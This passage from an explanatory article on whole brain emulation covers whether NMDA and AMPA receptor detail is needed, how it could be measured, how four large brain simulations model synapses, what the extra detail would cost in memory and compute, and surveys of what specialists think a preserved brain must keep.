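The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) defines an emulation as a model that reproduces a brain's outputs through the same internal causes, "at a chosen level of biophysical detail". A model with generic connections and a model with full receptor kinetics could both meet that definition.

Zanichelli and colleagues concentrate on the data that researchers most often consider necessary: the activity of single neurons, the wiring, and molecular labels that distinguish types of cell and synapse. Receptor types would come under the molecular labels. They list plasticity rules separately, with glial cells, hormones and gap junctions (direct electrical links between neurons), as things that might prove necessary. They think only experiments and models can settle which of these matter, and their report leaves out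 consciousness. Their hardware estimates are for emulations without lasting plasticity, which could not form new memories.

In their 2008 roadmap for whole brain emulation, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom described eleven possible levels of detail, from a model made of high-level computational modules to a quantum simulation. Individual synapses first matter at level 4.

| Level in the 2008 roadmap | What it adds | Closest degree of synaptic detail |
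|---|---|---|
| 4. Spiking neural network | Single spikes, and synapses whose state can change | Generic connections, with or without a plasticity rule |
| 5. Electrophysiology | Ion channels, currents and voltages in the parts of each neuron | Receptor kinetics |
| 6. Metabolome | Concentrations of transmitters and metabolites | Between kinetics and molecules |
| 7. Proteome | Concentrations of proteins, and gene activity | The molecules themselves |

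On this scale, an emulation can include plasticity one level before it includes NMDA receptors. In an informal poll at the workshop behind the roadmap, most participants thought an emulation would need a level between 4 and 6, so they did not agree on whether it would need receptors. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that emulating a human brain would take between 10¹⁵ and 10³⁰ operations per second, depending on the level. Zanichelli and colleagues still consider the requirement "radically uncertain".

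### Why a wiring diagram does not show the receptors

Nearly all synapse-level wiring diagrams come from electron microscopy. Technicians stain the tissue with heavy metals, cut it into sections a few tens of nanometres thick and image each one. The metals bind to membranes and dense clumps of protein, so the images show where two neurons meet, how large the contact is and often whether it is excitatory. At an excitatory synapse, AMPA and NMDA receptors sit together in a dense band of protein. The stain darkens the whole band, so the images do not distinguish the two receptor types.

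In 2021 Holler and colleagues recorded from connected neurons in slices of mouse somatosensory cortex, then examined the same synapses with an electron microscope and found that larger synapses produced stronger responses. But a neuron near its resting voltage responds mostly through AMPA receptors, so size mainly predicts the AMPA current. The number of NMDA receptors seems to vary less.

A modeller could therefore give every excitatory synapse the same NMDA conductance and scale only the AMPA conductance with synapse size. That would be a sensible first guess, but it leaves out the difference between feedback and feedforward synapses that the NMDA hypothesis depends on. The decay time would also remain unknown, because the image does not show whether the receptors contain NR2A or NR2B.

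*Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics* (Kording, Arkhipov and colleagues, 2026) argues that wiring and shape alone do not determine how a circuit behaves. A working synapse and a silent one can look the same in an electron microscope image.

### Where receptor data could come from

Several other methods give some information about receptors, but those that cover a lot of tissue do not resolve individual synapses.

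| Method | What it shows about receptors | Finest detail | Tissue covered | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expansion microscopy (LICONN) | Any protein that a suitable antibody labels | About 20 nm across, 50 nm in depth | About 0.001 mm³ of mouse brain | 2025 |
| Autoradiography | Average density of each receptor type | One cortical layer | V1 in three macaques | 2026 |
| Inference from cell type | Typical values for a pair of cell types | One cell type | 1 mm³ of mouse visual cortex | 2025 |
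| Inference from recorded activity | Only what the activity implies | One neuron, often 1 to 30 images per second | About a million neurons in mouse cortex | By 2025 |

In expansion microscopy, researchers embed tissue in a gel that swells in water. The swelling moves proteins apart, so an ordinary light microscope can separate structures that were too close together before. Antibodies carrying dyes mark chosen proteins. A version called LICONN can trace neurons about as accurately as electron microscopy and label proteins in the same volume. The synaptic markers that Zanichelli and colleagues describe are bassoon on the sending side, SHANK2 at excitatory synapses and gephyrin at inhibitory ones. None of these is a receptor. They show whether a connection is excitatory or inhibitory, which even a generic simulated connection needs, but not its mix of AMPA and NMDA receptors.

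Labelling the receptors as well is an obvious next step. It would be slow at LICONN's published speed of 0.001 mm³ in 6.5 hours. One microscope would need about nine months for a cubic millimetre and 370 years for a mouse brain of 500 mm³. Faster microscopes should help a great deal. According to Kording and colleagues' rough figures, the fastest expansion systems capture about 100 times as many image points per dollar as multi-beam electron microscopes, though at lower resolution.

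Autoradiography, the method behind the receptor gradient that Klatzmann and colleagues used, measures AMPA and NMDA receptors directly. The latest maps of macaque V1 give the density of 15 receptor types in each layer. NMDA receptors are about equally dense in layers 4B and 4C, although feedback bypasses 4C. This is mild evidence against the simple idea that NMDA receptors gather where feedback connections end. But each section is 20 micrometres thick, and a cube 20 micrometres on each side would hold about 4,000 synapses at the density found in mouse cortex, so feedback synapses could be rich in NMDA receptors without this showing up in the average.

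A modeller who knows the types of two connected neurons can look up how synapses between those types usually behave in slice recordings and apply those values to every matching pair, instead of measuring each synapse. Researchers have predicted the genetic types of somatostatin cells, a class of inhibitory neuron, from their shapes in a reconstructed cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex. However, feedback and feedforward axons often contact the same type of pyramidal neuron, so the modeller would also need separate recordings for each pathway, and few exist for visual cortex.

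Recorded activity is a poor guide to a synapse's receptors. In calcium imaging at 30 images per second, each image covers 33 ms, several times longer than an AMPA current lasts, and the calcium indicators are also slow. Very different circuits can also produce similar activity. In 2004, Prinz, Bucher and Marder simulated millions of versions of a small crustacean neural circuit and found that widely different synaptic strengths produced nearly the same rhythm.

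The emulators that Mitelut proposes would inherit this ambiguity, even if they learned from two years of recordings from 15 rodents, as Mitelut suggests.

Kording and colleagues propose to learn directly how a synapse's structure relates to its behaviour. Experimenters would stimulate and record from many synapses, then image the same synapses with molecular labels. A program trained on the paired recordings and images would estimate the strength and time course of other synapses from images alone, with an uncertainty for each estimate. They would test the program partly on drugs absent from the training data, a kind of test that a model without NMDA receptors should fail.

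The paired data do not exist yet, and Kording and colleagues think the program would need examples from hundreds of classes of synapse. They also warn that counting receptors is not the same as measuring a synapse's strength. Some relevant features, including the receptors' subunits, may be undetectable with current antibodies or disappear after death. This gap is serious for NMDA receptors because their decay time depends on their subunits.

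### How four simulations treat synapses

Shiu and colleagues published a model of the whole adult fruit fly brain in 2024. Its neurons are integrate-and-fire units. The strength of a connection is the number of synapses between two neurons, counted from electron microscopy images, multiplied by one constant for the entire brain. Whether the connection excites or inhibits depends on the transmitter, which a program predicted from the images. Despite this simplicity, the model correctly predicted how particular neurons contribute to feeding and grooming.

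Such models now need little hardware to run. In *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2*, Wang, Theilman and colleagues (2025) fitted 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses onto 12 specialised chips. *FPGAFly* (2026) describes a fly model of 166,700 neurons on a single programmable chip.

The fly model is the best evidence that a simulation can achieve a lot with generic connections. It is weaker evidence about visual cortex, because the model's tests did not include anything like figure-ground modulation.

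Isbister and colleagues' (2024) model of young rat somatosensory cortex has far more detailed synapses. It contains 4.2 million neurons with branching dendrites and more than 13 billion synapses. Excitatory synapses have both AMPA and NMDA currents, including the magnesium block, and their responses change over a rapid series of spikes. Ecker and colleagues later added a rule to the model that changes synaptic strength based on calcium. But an algorithm generated the wiring from statistics, so the model is not a copy of any particular rat's brain. It also has no higher visual areas to send feedback, so it cannot be used to test whether NMDA receptors matter for figure-ground modulation.

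Some simulations model neurons in detail but simplify their synapses. In November 2025 Rin Kuriyama, Kaaya Akira and colleagues presented a simulation of the whole mouse cortex, with 9 million branching neurons and 26 billion synapses, on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. According to *Specifications and Limitations*, the documentation for Neulite, the program they used, it supports only one kind of synapse, whose current rises and decays at fixed rates. The synapses have no magnesium block and the voltage-dependent channels are confined to the region around the cell body, so the dendrites cannot produce NMDA spikes or calcium spikes. Like Beniaguev's simulated neuron without NMDA receptors, these neurons may barely respond to feedback on the apical tuft. Anton Arkhipov, who worked on the simulation, told GeekWire that running such a model "does not mean that such a model is complete or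 accurate".

*CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest simulation so far, with 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain, and 100 trillion synapses. Feng and colleagues used brain scans to set how strongly each small region connects to the others, then assigned individual synapses at random within those limits. Each synapse has a fixed target, strength and delay. They left out plasticity because they consider the biological evidence too thin to set its parameters across a whole brain.

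| Simulation | Source of the wiring | Synapse model | Lasting plasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fly brain, 2024 | Traced from one fly | Generic | No |
| Rat somatosensory cortex, 2024 | Generated from statistics | AMPA and NMDA with magnesium block | Added later |
| Mouse cortex, 2025 | Generated from statistics | Fixed rise and decay, no magnesium block | No |
| Human-scale brain, 2026 | Brain scans, with random details | Generic | No |

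Of the four, only the fly model starts from the traced wiring of an individual brain, and only the rat model has NMDA kinetics. To test the NMDA hypothesis, an emulation of a monkey's V1 would need both.

### What the extra detail costs

The memory and computation needed to add receptors depend on how many numbers the computer must keep for each synapse and how often those numbers change. The assumptions in the table are 100 trillion synapses (as in CerebroSim), 4 bytes per number, an average firing rate of once per second per neuron, and simulation steps of 0.1 ms.

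| Scheme | Numbers per synapse | Memory | Updates per simulated second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic connection | 3 (target, strength, delay) | 1.2 petabytes | 10¹⁴ |
| AMPA and NMDA currents tracked at each synapse | 6 (adds an NMDA strength and the open fraction of each receptor) | 2.4 petabytes | 2 × 10¹⁸ |
| The same, with strength changing according to calcium | 7 (adds calcium) | 2.8 petabytes | 4 × 10¹⁸ |
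| Individual molecular species | 100 (a guess) | 40 petabytes | 10²⁰ |

The 18,432 computers that ran CerebroSim have about 10.6 petabytes of memory in total, enough for the first three schemes. Computing time is the bigger problem, because a generic connection has to be updated only when a spike arrives, while a receptor current changes at every time step.

A simulation can avoid most of that work by keeping one running total for AMPA and one for NMDA in each stretch of dendrite, instead of tracking each synapse separately. This works if all the NMDA currents on a stretch decay at the same rate, because their total then decays at that rate too, and the magnesium block depends on the voltage they share. With 86 billion neurons of five compartments each, this takes about 9 × 10¹⁵ updates per simulated second, less than 1/200 of the number needed to track every synapse. Memory falls to 1.6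 petabytes because each synapse stores only one additional value, its NMDA strength.

CerebroSim sustained about 2.4 × 10¹⁶ operations per second. At one operation per update, a machine of that speed would take about 0.4 seconds to compute pooled receptor currents for each simulated second, and nearly three minutes to run the calcium scheme. Real updates take several operations, so both figures are too low, but their ratio still indicates how much more computation the calcium scheme needs. Pooling fails for calcium because the simulation has to track how much entered each synapse through its own receptors. A plasticity rule based only on spike timing would need much less computation, but it would lose the direct link between NMDA current and learning.

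Feng and colleagues also found a way to use less memory than the first row of the table lists. Because their model's synapses are random and never change, the program can discard them and regenerate the same ones from a stored seed whenever a neuron fires. Together with a more compact index, this cut memory use to 21.8% of the original amount in a test on a small part of the model. The method cannot work for synapses that learn, or for an emulation of a real brain, whose measured synapses do not come from a random number generator.

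### What specialists think must be preserved

People who hope to emulate a preserved brain have to decide now which features of it to preserve. In *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025) surveyed 22 people who work on the long-term preservation of humans for possible revival. Of those who chose a standard answer, 81% agreed that long-term memories lie mainly in lasting changes to connections and synaptic strengths rather than in molecular details.

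McKenzie and colleagues also asked respondents what evidence would convince them that a brain's memories and identity had probably survived preservation. Traceable connections would be enough for 81%, and 43% would accept measurements of where molecules are. One respondent suggested adding the location, number and types of receptors. Four said that no indirect measurement could convince them. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that the respondents, who chose to work in this field, are probably more optimistic about it than other scientists.

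A survey of 312 neuroscientists by Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, also from 2025, is less open to that objection. About 70% thought that connections and synaptic strengths are the main basis of long-term memory, but respondents did not agree on which physical features or what scale of detail matter most. Their median estimate of the chance that a preserved brain's structure could in theory support a successful emulation was about 40%.

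Both surveys were mainly about memory, and synaptic strengths could store a person's memories even if their vision depends on NMDA kinetics. Agreement that strengths matter also doesn't fully settle which receptors matter, since a synapse's strength depends largely on how many AMPA receptors it has. If the chemicals that fix the tissue keep the receptors in place and recognisable to antibodies, researchers can preserve a brain first and decide later which receptors to measure.
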